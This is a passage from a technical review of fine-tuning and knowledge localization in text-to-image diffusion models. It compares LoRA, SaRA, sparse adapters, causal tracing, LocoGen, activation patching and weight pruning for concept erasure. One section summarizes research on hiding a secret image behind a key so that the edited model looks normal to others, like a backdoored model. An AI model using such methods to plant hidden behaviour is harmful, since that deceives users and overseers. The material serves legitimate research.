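Training all of cross-attention preserved a subject's identity better than training only keys and values, and training all the ordinary matrices preserved it better still. The larger set did better in both comparisons, so size alone could explain them. But size can't explain the results for the three sections of the U-Net, because training only the second half did not preserve identity well enough, even though it involved more parameters than training the ordinary matrices throughout the network. Being able to change parameters at every depth seems to matter more than how many are changed,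 at least for the five subjects in this test.

### Hiding a picture in selected layers

A new subject overlaps heavily with what the model has already learned. Hiding one exact picture behind a secret key is a harder test, because nothing in the original model links the two. In 2025, Chen, Yang and colleagues did this with 86.3% fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning (*Hiding Images in Diffusion Models by Editing Learned Score Functions*).

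The key consists of a random seed, which generates a noise image z, and a secret denoising step t. Anyone who has the key can recover the picture in a single step:

x = (1/√ᾱ_t) · ( z − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(z, t) )

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the error in x. A second term in the loss penalises differences between the edited and original denoisers' predictions on ordinary images, so the model should look normal to everyone else, as a backdoored model does.

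To choose which layers to adapt, Chen and colleagues summed the squared gradient of the loss for each weight over 50 iterations and counted the weights in each layer whose sum exceeded a threshold. They applied LoRA to the layers with the highest counts. They evaluated both the hidden picture and the model's ordinary output using PSNR, which measures in decibels how closely two images match. The results are for 32 × 32 pixel images.

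| Layers trained | Hidden picture against the secret image | Ordinary images against the original model's |
|---|---|---|
| 5 most sensitive | 47.48 | 31.55 |
| 15 most sensitive | 52.90 | 31.06 |
| 45 most sensitive | 54.04 | 27.87 |
| Full fine-tuning | 53.55 | 23.98 |

With 15 layers, the hidden picture was recovered almost as accurately as with full fine-tuning, and ordinary images changed much less. FID barely changed, from 4.79 to 4.77. At 256 × 256 pixels, the method needed 45 layers and raised FID from 7.46 to 8.39. Hiding four pictures instead of one at that resolution lowered the match with the original model's images from 23.31 to 17.78 decibels, so only a limited amount can be added without harming ordinary output.

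Training fewer layers clearly reduced the side effects. But every row for selected layers uses the most sensitive ones, so the comparison can't show whether 15 random layers would have done as well. The 86.3% reduction also leaves 13.7% of the original trainable parameters, far more than SVDiff trains for a new subject.

### Training the smallest weights

Hu, Zhang and colleagues based SaRA on their finding that zeroing the smallest 10%, or even 20%, of the weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0 barely affected the output. At some thresholds, FID improved slightly. This agrees with the results for DiT-XL/2 at 20% sparsity.

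They then tested whether the model's design made these weights useless, or whether they were just small by chance. They took a Stable Diffusion model trained on face photographs, marked the smallest 1% of its weights, and continued training on the same photographs. By the end, only 1% of the marked weights were still below the size threshold used to mark them, and about 1% of the unmarked weights had fallen below it. A marked weight was therefore no more likely than any other to end up small, which suggests that the weights were small by chance.

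SaRA trains only the smallest weights, those below a set threshold, and freezes the rest. Scattered changes can have high rank and overfit a small dataset, so it penalises the sum of the trained weights' singular values, a standard substitute for penalising rank directly. Halfway through training, it selects the weights that are still below the threshold, usually 15–20% of the original selection, and trains only those. This step reduced the share of selected weights that were still tiny at the end from 15% to 2%. SaRA also stores gradients only for the weights it trains, which cuts memory use by more than 40% compared with LoRA.

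Hu, Zhang and colleagues compared SaRA with LoRA on five visual styles, including Barbie and cyberpunk. The table shows FID and CLIP scores averaged over the five styles. FID compares the generated images with the new style, and a lower score means the model learned the style better. A higher CLIP score means the images match the prompts more closely.

| Model | Weights trained | LoRA, FID | SaRA, FID | LoRA, CLIP | SaRA, CLIP |
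|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 50 million | 150.74 | 134.96 | 27.96 | 27.08 |
| SD 1.5 | 20 million | 148.77 | 136.92 | 27.97 | 27.53 |
| SD 1.5 | 5 million | 151.58 | 147.80 | 28.00 | 27.73 |
| SD 2.0 | 50 million | 159.21 | 150.80 | 28.02 | 27.65 |
| SD 2.0 | 20 million | 159.38 | 155.49 | 28.16 | 28.03 |
| SD 2.0 | 5 million | 159.01 | 158.90 | 27.99 | 28.03 |
| SD 3.0 | 50 million | 158.69 | 155.15 | 27.85 | 28.06 |
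| SD 3.0 | 20 million | 156.94 | 157.52 | 27.95 | 27.96 |
| SD 3.0 | 5 million | 156.61 | 166.59 | 27.87 | 28.30 |

SaRA learned the style better in seven of the nine cases and matched the prompts better in four. On a combined score of the two measures, it scored higher in seven cases and tied in two. With 50 million trained weights on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SaRA learned the styles almost as well as training all the weights did, and it followed prompts better. Training all the weights gave an FID of 133.69 and a CLIP score of 26.42. An earlier version of the paper, *SaRA* (2024), also includes DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately. With 50 million trained weights on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the combined scores were 1.55 for SaRA and 1.53 for DoRA.

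These measures give little information about how fine-tuning affects images outside the new style. To test this directly, Xiong and colleagues generated 50,000 images from ordinary prompts after fine-tuning and computed their FID. For the new style, they used KID, a distance similar to FID that works better on small samples. Lower scores are better for both.

| Dataset and model | Weights trained | LoRA, new style (KID × 1,000) | SaRA, new style (KID × 1,000) | LoRA, ordinary images (FID) | SaRA, ordinary images (FID) |
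|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiArt, SD 1.5 | 1.6 million | 47.62 | 54.61 | 18.71 | 18.48 |
| WikiArt, SD 1.5 | 21.4 million | 40.45 | 25.59 | 18.93 | 33.16 |
| WikiArt, SD 1.5 | 50 million | 32.36 | 17.55 | 18.65 | 55.71 |
| Anime, SD 1.5 | 1.6 million | 63.44 | 41.44 | 19.94 | 27.44 |
| Anime, SD 1.5 | 21.4 million | 30.01 | 30.41 | 20.64 | 90.70 |
| Anime, SD 1.5 | 50 million | 34.90 | 38.06 | 21.68 | 180.93 |
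| Pokémon, SD 3 | 2.5 million | 17.33 | 18.25 | 26.97 | 24.58 |
| Pokémon, SD 3 | 10 million | 21.17 | 48.97 | 27.77 | 47.69 |

SaRA did about as much damage to ordinary images as LoRA, or somewhat more, when it trained few weights, but far more when it trained many. Even with many weights, it didn't learn the new style better on two of the three datasets in the table. The two groups also disagree about face photographs. Hu, Zhang and colleagues report that SaRA had the best FID of all the methods they tried, while Xiong and colleagues found it the worst of five, at 37.89 against LoRA's 33.05. Xiong and colleagues were not neutral, because they were comparing SaRA with their own method, but the gaps in the table are too large to dismiss for that reason.

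The pruning formulas suggest why SaRA can do so much damage by training weights that are safe to delete. By the Optimal Brain Damage estimate, moving a weight by an amount u does damage of about ½ · h · u², where h is the curvature, whatever the weight's original size. Deleting a tiny weight moves it very little, so the damage is small even if h is large. For example, deleting a weight of 0.0005 moves it by only 0.0005. If training moves it by 0.01 instead, it moves 20 times as far and does about 400 times the damage.

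### Would a random subset do as well?

Hu, Zhang and colleagues ran this control on one style, called Expedition.

| Weights trained | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest, full SaRA | 131.56 | 27.34 |
| Smallest, without the rank penalty or the second selection | 134.75 | 27.01 |
| Random | 133.57 | 26.58 |
| Largest | 130.55 | 25.42 |

Full SaRA beat random selection on both measures. But if the random run left out SaRA's rank penalty and second selection, the fair comparison is with the second row, where training random weights matched the style slightly better and training the smallest weights matched the prompts slightly better. In either comparison, training random weights matched the style about as well as training the smallest ones.

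Xiong and colleagues tested a more careful selection. They gave every weight a score and trained the scores so that the model could still predict noise on ordinary images with the low-scoring weights set to zero. They then fine-tuned only the low-scoring weights. On WikiArt, with 21.4 million weights, this gave a better (lower) FID than LoRA for both the new style (17.15 against 40.45) and ordinary images (18.52 against 18.93). But on the anime images, with 50 million weights, it raised the FID of ordinary images to 87.20, four times LoRA's figure. This selection method also tests only whether weights can be removed safely, which doesn't show that they can be changed safely.

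Xiong and colleagues compared the 12 million weights they selected with random selections of the same size. Their selection scored 20.06 on the new style and 5.67 on ordinary images (KID × 1,000; lower is better). Random weights from linear layers, the same kind their selection used, scored 20.94 and 6.09. Random weights from the whole network scored 22.90 and 6.01. For learning the style, choosing the right kind of layer helped more than choosing particular weights within it. The advantage on ordinary images was small compared with the reported standard deviations for that measure, 3.72 to 4.52.

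In a third comparison, *Sparse High Rank Adapters* (Bhardwaj, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) trained about 2% of the weights in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It tested several ways of choosing them, including by the size of the gradient, by the gradient times the weight, and by a fixed pattern of certain rows or columns of each matrix plus its diagonal. On one painting style, the fixed pattern scored 31.2 for human preference, compared with 30.3 and 29.8 for the gradient-based selections and 24.7 for LoRA. On a second style, the fixed pattern tied for best at 34.2, and LoRA scored 32.6. Applying the trained changes at half strength removed most of LoRA's deficit, and the preference score doesn't measure how much of the style a model has learned. Still, choosing weights by gradient gave no advantage over the fixed pattern.

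Bhardwaj and colleagues found something similar in language models. Average accuracy across three tasks was 78.45% when they trained the largest 1% of the weights for every task, and 77.54% when they trained a different 1% for each task, moving down the ranking by size. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) reviews other language-model studies in which random selection worked reasonably well, including one where it beat LoRA on mathematical reasoning. Rios, Dognin and colleagues relied on random selection alone in *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025).

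In both kinds of model, training any of many different parameter subsets can add the new behaviour. The choice of subset mainly affects how well the model learns it and how much else changes. Success with one small subset is therefore evidence only that training that subset is sufficient.

### Important weights can be bad ones to train

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether a language model's most important weights are also the best ones to train. Some language models contain "super weights", single weights whose removal ruins the model. Setting two of them to zero in OLMo-1B, which has 1.28 billion weights, raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 13 to 47,951. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

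They then trained only these weights and others like them, ranked by size. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell to between 25% and 26.3%, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Also training each weight's neighbours in the matrix, up to 36,864 weights in total, did not help. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of layer, excluding the super weights, raised accuracy to 64.18%, and LoRA on those layers raised it to 68.77%.

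The random result comes from a single run. Also, very few of the 8,192 weights labelled super weights can meet the strict definition. Across 1,000 text samples, only 58 weights produced one of the largest spikes in the network's activations, and only nine did so every time. The training result is therefore mostly about very large weights. Subramanian and colleagues themselves found that size does not reliably identify super weights, since deleting the largest weights in five other language models had no measurable effect.

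The researchers' explanation fits the formula for how much the loss rises when a weight changes. The loss curves sharply around a super weight, so even a modest change to it raises the loss a lot unless other weights change with it. LoRA changes whole layers in a coordinated way, and it succeeded with much smaller changes to each weight.

The nearest comparison for diffusion models is the run that trained the largest weights on the Expedition style. That model learned the style better than with any other selection of weights, but its images matched prompts worst. The damage was similar in kind but much milder, and the model didn't collapse. This doesn't settle whether diffusion models have super weights. To find out, researchers would need to delete single weights from a denoiser, starting with those behind its largest activations, and check whether image quality collapses. None of the diffusion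 experiments described so far did this.

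## Finding the layers that control a style, an object or written text

Although fine-tuning can add a new behaviour through many different sets of weights, an ability the model already has, such as imitating Van Gogh's style, may still depend on particular parts of the network. Researchers have looked for these parts mainly layer by layer. They keep the weights fixed, change what one layer receives or outputs while the model generates an image, and check how this affects the image.

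### Restoring one layer at a time

Causal tracing is the method that researchers used to locate facts in GPT-J. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion. For a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", it takes three runs:

1. The clean run generates the image normally, and the program saves each layer's activations (the numbers that the layer outputs).
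2. The corrupted run adds Gaussian noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh", so the image loses the style.
3. The restored run repeats the corrupted run, but the program copies in one layer's activations from the clean run at every denoising step.

If the style comes back, the layer counts as causal. The effect of restoring layer i is

effect_i = | CLIPScore(restored image, caption) − CLIPScore(corrupted image, caption) |

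The second score is the same for every layer, so Basu, Zhao and colleagues ranked layers by the first score alone. To set a cut-off, they used ten prompts for each attribute and asked people whether the restored images matched their captions. They then ran the method on a larger set of captions, including 168 for objects, 560 for styles and 560 for colours.

The U-Net was divided into 70 layers. The causal layers were spread widely, most densely in the second half, and differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer (which relates positions in the image to one another) restored style but not objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle block restored only actions. Cross-attention otherwise mattered little, which is surprising because the prompt enters the U-Net only through cross-attention. Most of the causal layers were self-attention layers or blocks of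 convolutions.

Restoration finds places where information about the picture is available, but that information may have been computed somewhere else. This seems to be true of the first self-attention layer, one of the causal layers that Basu, Zhao and colleagues describe as storing knowledge. It comes before the first cross-attention layer, so within any one step the prompt hasn't reached it yet. Its activations differ between the clean and corrupted runs only because the two half-finished images already differ, so copying the clean activations over puts information about a Van Gogh-like picture into the corrupted run. Restoring some layers brought back nearly the original image even after the researchers had added noise to the vectors for the whole prompt.

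The result was much simpler in the text encoder, which has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a feed-forward layer. For all four attributes, only the first self-attention layer restored the image, and only at the last token of the subject ("Gogh" in "Van Gogh").

A year later, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) found that this pattern did not hold in other models, including DeepFloyd IF, which uses the language model T5 as its text encoder.

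| Model | Text encoder | Causal layers in the text encoder | Causal layers in the U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 and v2.1 | one CLIP network | one | widely spread |
| SDXL | two CLIP networks | no single one | about 5% of layers |
| DeepFloyd IF | T5 | no single one | no strong ones |

They conclude that a single causal layer appears only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself. SDXL may lack such a layer because its U-Net receives vectors from two encoders, so restoring a layer in one leaves the other's output corrupted. Using causal tracing, they found no layer to edit in DeepFloyd IF.

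### Giving a few layers a different prompt

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues therefore introduced a second method, LocoGen. All the cross-attention layers of a U-Net normally receive the same text vectors. LocoGen gives a few neighbouring layers the vectors of a different prompt. For example, those layers receive "a painting" while the rest receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the image loses the Van Gogh style, those layers control that style.

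LocoGen tries every run of m adjacent cross-attention layers and scores the images with CLIP. For styles and objects, it picks the run that most reduces similarity to the original prompt. For facts, such as who the British monarch is, it picks the run that most increases similarity to the new prompt. It uses the smallest m that passes a threshold. Testing only adjacent layers keeps the search small. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, so there are 66 runs of five layers but about 12.1 million ways to choose any five. However, LocoGen can't detect a style that depends on two layers far apart.

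The table shows where each run of controlling layers starts. The layer numbers show which attributes share layers within a model, but they don't reliably identify positions in the U-Net because the paper numbers layers inconsistently. The paper also gives two different values of m for some models.

| Model | Layers swapped (m) | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
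| OpenJourney | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 2 or 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 3 to 5 | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 3 | 12 for Van Gogh, 16 for Monet | varies | 6 for the British monarch, 12 for the US president |

OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images from Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Its controlling layers are the same as v1.5's, so Basu, Rezaei and colleagues suggest that which layers have control depends more on architecture than on training data. But v2.1 has a similar U-Net, and different layers control objects and facts in it. A simpler explanation is that OpenJourney started from v1.5's weights and fine-tuning didn't change which layers have control.

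Five people then checked 132 pairs of images, 33 from each model except DeepFloyd IF. They rated how far the swap had removed or replaced the attribute, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The paper reports that 92.58% of ratings confirmed the effect, but it counts every rating of 2 or more as confirmation.

| Attribute | Rated 2 or more | Rated 4 or more | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 100.00% | 86.67% | 59.17% |
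| Objects | 92.22% | 62.22% | 39.44% |
| Style | 90.28% | 37.50% | 13.89% |

Swapping the prompt in a few layers usually changed which person appeared but rarely removed a painter's style completely. Some information about style must therefore reach the image through the other layers.

Cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion v1.5 looked unimportant for style under causal tracing, but LocoGen found two that controlled it. Both results can be right because the methods test different things. Causal tracing tests whether one layer with the right information is enough to produce the style when all the others have the wrong information, while LocoGen tests whether the style survives when only a few layers lose the right information.

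Suppose a style appears only if layers A and B both receive the painter's name. Restoring only one layer doesn't bring the style back, but swapping the prompt in either one removes it. If either layer alone is enough, restoring one brings the style back, but swapping the prompt in only one has no effect. A layer can therefore pass one test and fail the other, depending on how much the layers can replace each other.

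### Which word appears on the sign

Text in an image is easier to score than style because software can read the letters. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues, 2025) looks for the layers that determine which word the model draws, using pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as two versions of 'A sign that says "..."'.

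LocoGen's swap works in SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, but not in Stable Diffusion 3, whose later blocks never receive the original text vectors. Activation patching avoids this problem. The program generates an image from the new prompt and saves the keys and values that each attention layer computes from the text. It then generates an image from the old prompt and, in one chosen layer, overwrites the text's keys and values with the saved ones. The keys and values from the image stay as they are.

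The researchers tested each layer this way on 200 prompts, 100 from each of two benchmarks, and kept the layers with the strongest effect on the word.

| Model | Layers found | Parameters | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 3 of 70 | 15.7 million | 0.61% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 1 of 22 | 8.9 million | 0.21% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1 of 24 | 4.7 million | 0.23% |

The result supports the claim that most of the prompt's information about wording enters the image through less than 1% of the parameters. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim than the experiment supports, that less than 1% of the parameters influence the text in an image. The SDXL figure is exactly the size of the key and value matrices in three layers (3 × 2 × 2,048 × 1,280 = 15.7 million). It leaves out the weights that turn the information into letter shapes and place them on a sign, which the experiment didn't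 test.

Patching different numbers of SDXL's layers shows how much of the effect these three account for. Each word's score is an F1 score, which combines the share of letters in the image that belong to the word with the share of the word's letters that appear in the image. Unrelated words have some letters in common, so the score for the new word starts at 0.19. The last column is SSIM, a measure of similarity between images that equals 1 when they are identical.

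| Layers patched | Old word | New word | Similarity to the original image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| 70 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

Patching three layers raised the score for the new word by 0.13 points, compared with 0.15 for patching all 70, and changed the rest of the image much less. Patching only the first of the three layers did almost nothing to produce the new word. SDXL spells badly, which left little room for differences to show. Even its unpatched images scored only 0.34 for the word in their own prompt.

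Stable Diffusion 3 spells better, but patching a single layer gives less control over the text it writes. Staniszewski and colleagues compared patching with a modified version of prompt-to-prompt, an editing method that changes attention throughout the network. On the simpler benchmark, the new word scored 0.68 with one layer patched and 0.90 with prompt-to-prompt. On the harder one, the scores were 0.39 and 0.66. Other layers in Stable Diffusion 3 therefore probably affect the wording too, although patching preserved the rest of the image better (0.74 against 0.58 on the simpler benchmark).

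The located layers do seem specialised for written text. When the researchers changed both the word and the scene in the patched prompt, SDXL drew the new word but kept the old scene. Patching barely changed the image's CLIP similarity to the old scene (0.727 before, 0.724 after) or to the new one (0.436 before, 0.440 after).

Locating the layer that controls written text makes it possible to replace an offensive word in an image without changing much else. The researchers tested 400 prompts that each asked for a harmful word, and scored the text in the images for toxicity. In Stable Diffusion 3, patching a harmless word into that one layer gave a toxicity score of 0.018. Using a negative prompt to exclude the harmful word gave 0.407. Changing the word in the whole prompt gave 0.015, but altered the image more (SSIM of 0.51, compared with 0.70 for patching).

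A smaller experiment shows that an offensive word affects the letters in the image mainly through the located layer, but also affects a person's face through other layers. The prompts asked Stable Diffusion 3 for a young man with a strong emotion on his face, holding a sign with a swear word on it. When the researchers replaced the swear word in the whole prompt, his face became less angry and more neutral. When they replaced it only in the located layer, the sign changed but his face did not become more neutral, although some angry faces looked more afraid.

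### Measuring attention in diffusion transformers

Patching needs a separate test for every layer, and FLUX has 57 blocks. Zarei and colleagues instead estimated each block's influence from the attention operation during ordinary generation. For text token j and image token i, the attention contribution is

cont_{i,j} = ‖ Σ_h attn^h_{i,j} · v^h_j W_O^h ‖₂

Here h runs over the attention heads, attn^h_{i,j} is the attention weight between the two tokens, v^h_j is the text token's value vector, and W_O^h is the matrix that maps the head's output back into the image's representation. The formula gives the length of the vector that the word adds to that part of the image. A word can receive a lot of attention and still contribute little if its value vector is short or if the heads' contributions cancel.

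The program averages this number over all image tokens and many images, then ranks the blocks by their score for the words of interest. To check the ranking, Zarei and colleagues gave the K highest-ranked blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" in place of "the Batman walking through a desert". In FLUX, they did this by running both prompts and copying the neutral prompt's text vectors into the selected blocks.

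The experiments covered PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX, using 1,108 artists and 171 other subjects: characters, celebrities, landmarks, animals and unsafe content. The influential blocks were concentrated in a narrow part of SANA and more widely spread in PixArt-α. In FLUX, withholding the subject from the most influential blocks removed characters, landmarks and celebrities much more effectively than animals. Animals might be harder to suppress because they are more common in ordinary pictures than any one celebrity, but the experiment doesn't test this.

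Differences within a category can be just as large. In PixArt-α, withholding the artist's name from 4 of the 28 blocks was enough to make about 80% of the artists' styles unrecognisable to an automatic style measure. Picasso's style typically required 6 to 8 blocks and Van Gogh's about 12, or 43% of the network. Localisation studies usually use Van Gogh as their example, but results for his style may not apply to most other artists.

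Zarei and colleagues also compared their ranking with a brute-force search that tried all 28 runs of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α, including runs that wrap around from the last block to the first. The best run lowered the style score from 0.8481 to 0.7669, and the six blocks with the highest attention contribution lowered it to 0.7781. Ranking by attention contribution achieved 86% of the reduction in about 1/28 of the time. The ranking isn't limited to adjacent blocks, so it could have produced the best run, but it produced a less effective set. A word's contribution at one block can be large without greatly affecting the finished image, because later blocks can change or cancel it.

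### Choosing where to edit

In GPT-J, edits worked at nearly every layer, including those that causal tracing had not identified. Hase and colleagues add that a successful edit in one layer doesn't show that the change has to be made there or that it works best there.

In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, causal tracing did predict where an edit would work. Basu, Zhao and colleagues removed styles and objects and updated facts by rewriting one matrix in the first self-attention layer, the only layer that tracing identified as causal. The same kind of edit in any of the other 11 self-attention layers left the images almost unchanged, although the comparison used only one editing method.

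In the U-Net of Stable Diffusion v1.5, as in the language model GPT-J, an edit can succeed in layers that causal tracing doesn't pick out. Causal tracing had found the U-Net's cross-attention layers mostly unimportant, yet Basu, Rezaei and colleagues removed styles and objects by rewriting the key and value matrices of just two of them.

LocoGen is a better guide to such edits because its swap does almost the same thing. The edit changes the matrices so that "Van Gogh" produces roughly the keys and values that "a painting" used to produce. LocoGen gives the layer those keys and values directly, without changing any weights. If the swap removes the style, an accurate edit should too. A successful edit is then useful in practice, but it adds little evidence that the layer stored the style, because both experiments block the same information at the same point.

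LocoGen found controlling layers in DeepFloyd IF, but editing them produced images that didn't make sense. The edit changed only the layers' response to the last token of the subject. This works for CLIP because each of its tokens can draw only on earlier ones. In T5, which DeepFloyd IF uses, tokens draw on the whole prompt, so later tokens also contain information about the subject. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues suggest that this is why the edit failed, in which case the editing method was unsuitable but the layers may have been the right ones.

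The layers that control a style or object may not be the best ones to edit. For objects and facts, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues report better results from editing only the located layers than from editing all of them, but they support this only with example images. Zarei and colleagues fine-tuned 5 of PixArt-α's 28 blocks to remove each of 30 artists' styles. This removed the styles about as well as fine-tuning all the blocks, did less damage to other images, and used about 30% less memory. But the advantage could come from training fewer blocks, regardless of which ones. A comparison with five other blocks would show whether the choice of blocks matters.

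Staniszewski and colleagues compared training LoRA on SDXL's three located layers with training it on all 70 cross-attention layers. They wanted to improve the model's spelling and used 74,285 images that contained text. Training all 70 layers improved spelling faster at first, but after about 20 epochs the model began to overfit and its images became much less varied. Training only the three located layers led to better spelling with little loss of variety. The three layers also did better with 20,000 images than all 70 did with 200,000.

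The researchers then trained other sets of three neighbouring layers. Training them improved spelling far less than training the located layers did, and some sets made it worse than in the original SDXL. Every set had three layers, so the position of the layers must have mattered.

This can still be consistent with the studies in which fine-tuning random weights worked about as well as fine-tuning selected ones. Those random weights were scattered across the network, so some of them probably fell in whichever layers the task needed, while three neighbouring layers can miss those layers. For fine-tuning, including the right layers may matter much more than which weights a developer chooses within them.

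## Finding individual neurons and weights behind a concept

The largest feed-forward layers in Stable Diffusion's U-Net have almost 20 million weights each, and a concept may depend on only a small part of them. Several groups have therefore scored individual weights by their relevance to one concept, set the highest-scoring ones to zero, and checked whether the model can still generate it.

### Comparing prompts with and without the concept

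Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, searched the 16 feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion v1.5. A feed-forward layer processes each image position separately, in two steps:

h = σ(W₁z)

z′ = W₂h

W₁ turns the input z into a longer list of hidden values, σ is a non-linear function, and W₂ combines the hidden values into the output. ConceptPrune deletes weights only from W₂.

To find the weights behind Van Gogh's style, the program runs the model on prompts such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and again on "a cat", starting from the same noise. It computes the Wanda score (the weight's absolute value times the norm of its input) of every weight in W₂ for both sets of prompts. It marks a weight that passes two tests:

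1. With the style in the prompt, the weight's score is in the top 2% of its row.
2. The score is higher with the style than without it.

The program repeats this for the first ten of 50 denoising steps and zeroes every weight that it marked at least once.

Chavhan and colleagues call the marked weights "skilled neurons", but each one is a single weight, not a whole output unit. The second test, however, applies to whole hidden units. Both scores use the same absolute value for a weight, so they can differ only in the input norm. All the weights that multiply the same hidden value have the same input norms, so they pass or fail together.

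The marked weights made up less than 3% of the matrices searched and about 0.12% of the model, or roughly a million weights. Zeroing them removed objects as well as styles. The object test used ImageNette, a set of ten object classes such as churches, parachutes and golf balls. ResNet-50, an image classifier, recognised the erased class in 1.8% of images on average and the other classes in 80.4%.

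The researchers also tried the reverse for Van Gogh, zeroing weights whose scores were higher without the style. In their example images, the object became distorted but the style remained. This suggests that the comparison separates weights that matter for the style from those that matter for the object, although they didn't measure how often it works.

### Estimating what zeroing a weight would do

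A weight can have a high Wanda score and still barely affect the image, because later layers may cancel its contribution. *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Doan, 2024) therefore introduced CAD (Component Attribution for Diffusion Model), which uses the gradient to take the later layers into account.

CAD needs a number J(c, w) that measures how strongly a model with weights w generates concept c. If the weights change from w to w̃, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

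J(c, w̃) ≈ J(c, w) + Σ_i (w̃_i − w_i) · ∂J/∂w_i

Zeroing only weight i makes w̃_i = 0 and leaves every other term in the sum at zero. The remaining term is −w_i · ∂J/∂w_i, so

J(c, w) − J(c, w̃) ≈ w_i · ∂J/∂w_i

The right-hand side is the weight's CAD score, an estimate of how much J would fall if the weight were zero. Here is an example with three weights.

| Weight | Gradient ∂J/∂w | Score | Estimated effect of zeroing it |
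|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | J falls by 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | J falls by 0.2 |
| −1.0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | J rises by 0.8 |

The largest weight has the least influence, because changing it barely changes J. The third weight counts against the concept, so zeroing it should make the concept more likely to appear. The sign of its score depends on the gradient as well as the weight, so the same negative weight would score +0.8 if its gradient were −0.8.

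To erase a concept, Nguyen and colleagues define J as the average squared difference between the model's noise predictions for the concept's prompt and for an empty prompt. If J fell to zero, the word "church" would affect the image no more than an empty prompt does. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every weight. Measuring each weight's effect on J directly would require zeroing many random sets of weights and fitting a linear model to the results. Earlier work on image classifiers needed 100,000 such trials to analyse a single prediction.

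Unlike the curvature-based pruning formulas, CAD can use the slope because J is not the training loss, so training did not minimise it. However, a first-order estimate is reliable only for small changes and ignores interactions between weights. Nguyen and colleagues checked it by zeroing a small random set of weights in Stable Diffusion v1.4, 1,000 times. The predicted and actual changes in J correlated well. But random sets contain few of the highest-scoring weights, so this check gives little evidence that the estimate is accurate for the sets CAD removes.

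### Testing the localisation hypothesis

Nguyen and colleagues' localisation hypothesis is that a small number of weights hold the knowledge of a concept, and that removing them stops the model from generating that concept without affecting others. To test this, they zeroed 0.1% of the weights for each ImageNette class in turn, generated 500 images per class and counted how many of them ResNet-50 recognised.

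They compared CAD with ConceptPrune and three methods that change weights without zeroing them. ESD fine-tunes the model to steer away from the concept, while UCE and RECE rewrite cross-attention matrices so that the concept's name produces something else. The last two columns of the table are averages over all ten choices of erased class.

| Method | "Church" recognised after erasing it | Other classes recognised | Erased class, average | Other classes, average |
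|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 76.2% | 78.4% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| ConceptPrune | 21.0% | 65.0% | 13.3% | 66.0% |
| ESD | 3.6% | 65.2% | 0.7% | 51.2% |
| UCE | 15.2% | 80.2% | 3.3% | 78.9% |
| RECE | 1.2% | 80.5% | 0.1% | 77.8% |
| CAD | 1.6% | 73.5% | 1.8% | 71.2% |

CAD almost eliminated churches, which supports the first half of the hypothesis. The second half holds only roughly, since recognition of the other classes fell by about five percentage points when CAD erased "church" and by seven on average. RECE erased the classes more completely than CAD and did almost no damage to the others, although Nguyen and colleagues describe CAD as on a par with UCE and RECE.

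The paper doesn't give the number of weights zeroed. The results in the table come from the feed-forward layers, which have about 149 million weights in this U-Net, so 0.1% is about 149,000. Choosing them by score matters, since zeroing the smallest 10% of all the weights barely affects the images.

ConceptPrune did much worse in Nguyen and colleagues' test than in its own paper (13.3% against 1.8% for erased classes, and 66.0% against 80.4% for the others). They ran it on v1.4 instead of v1.5 and had to guess a setting that the paper doesn't specify, so they may not have reproduced the method exactly. But some of the original figures are also hard to believe. After erasing one class, Chavhan and colleagues report 98.6% recognition for the other nine. The unedited v1.4 never exceeded 86.1% in Nguyen and colleagues' test, so ConceptPrune would have had to make the model much better at generating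 the other nine classes.

CAD's success also depended on which kind of layer it pruned.

| Layers pruned with CAD | Erased class recognised, average | Other classes recognised, average |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| Cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Residual connections | 19.0% | 20.9% |

Zeroing the highest-scoring weights in cross-attention badly damaged the other classes and still left a quarter of the images of the erased class recognisable. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the weights outside the feed-forward layers are highly entangled, meaning that the same weights serve many concepts. However, UCE and RECE edit cross-attention with little damage, so concepts can be removed there, though zeroing individual weights is a poor way to do it.

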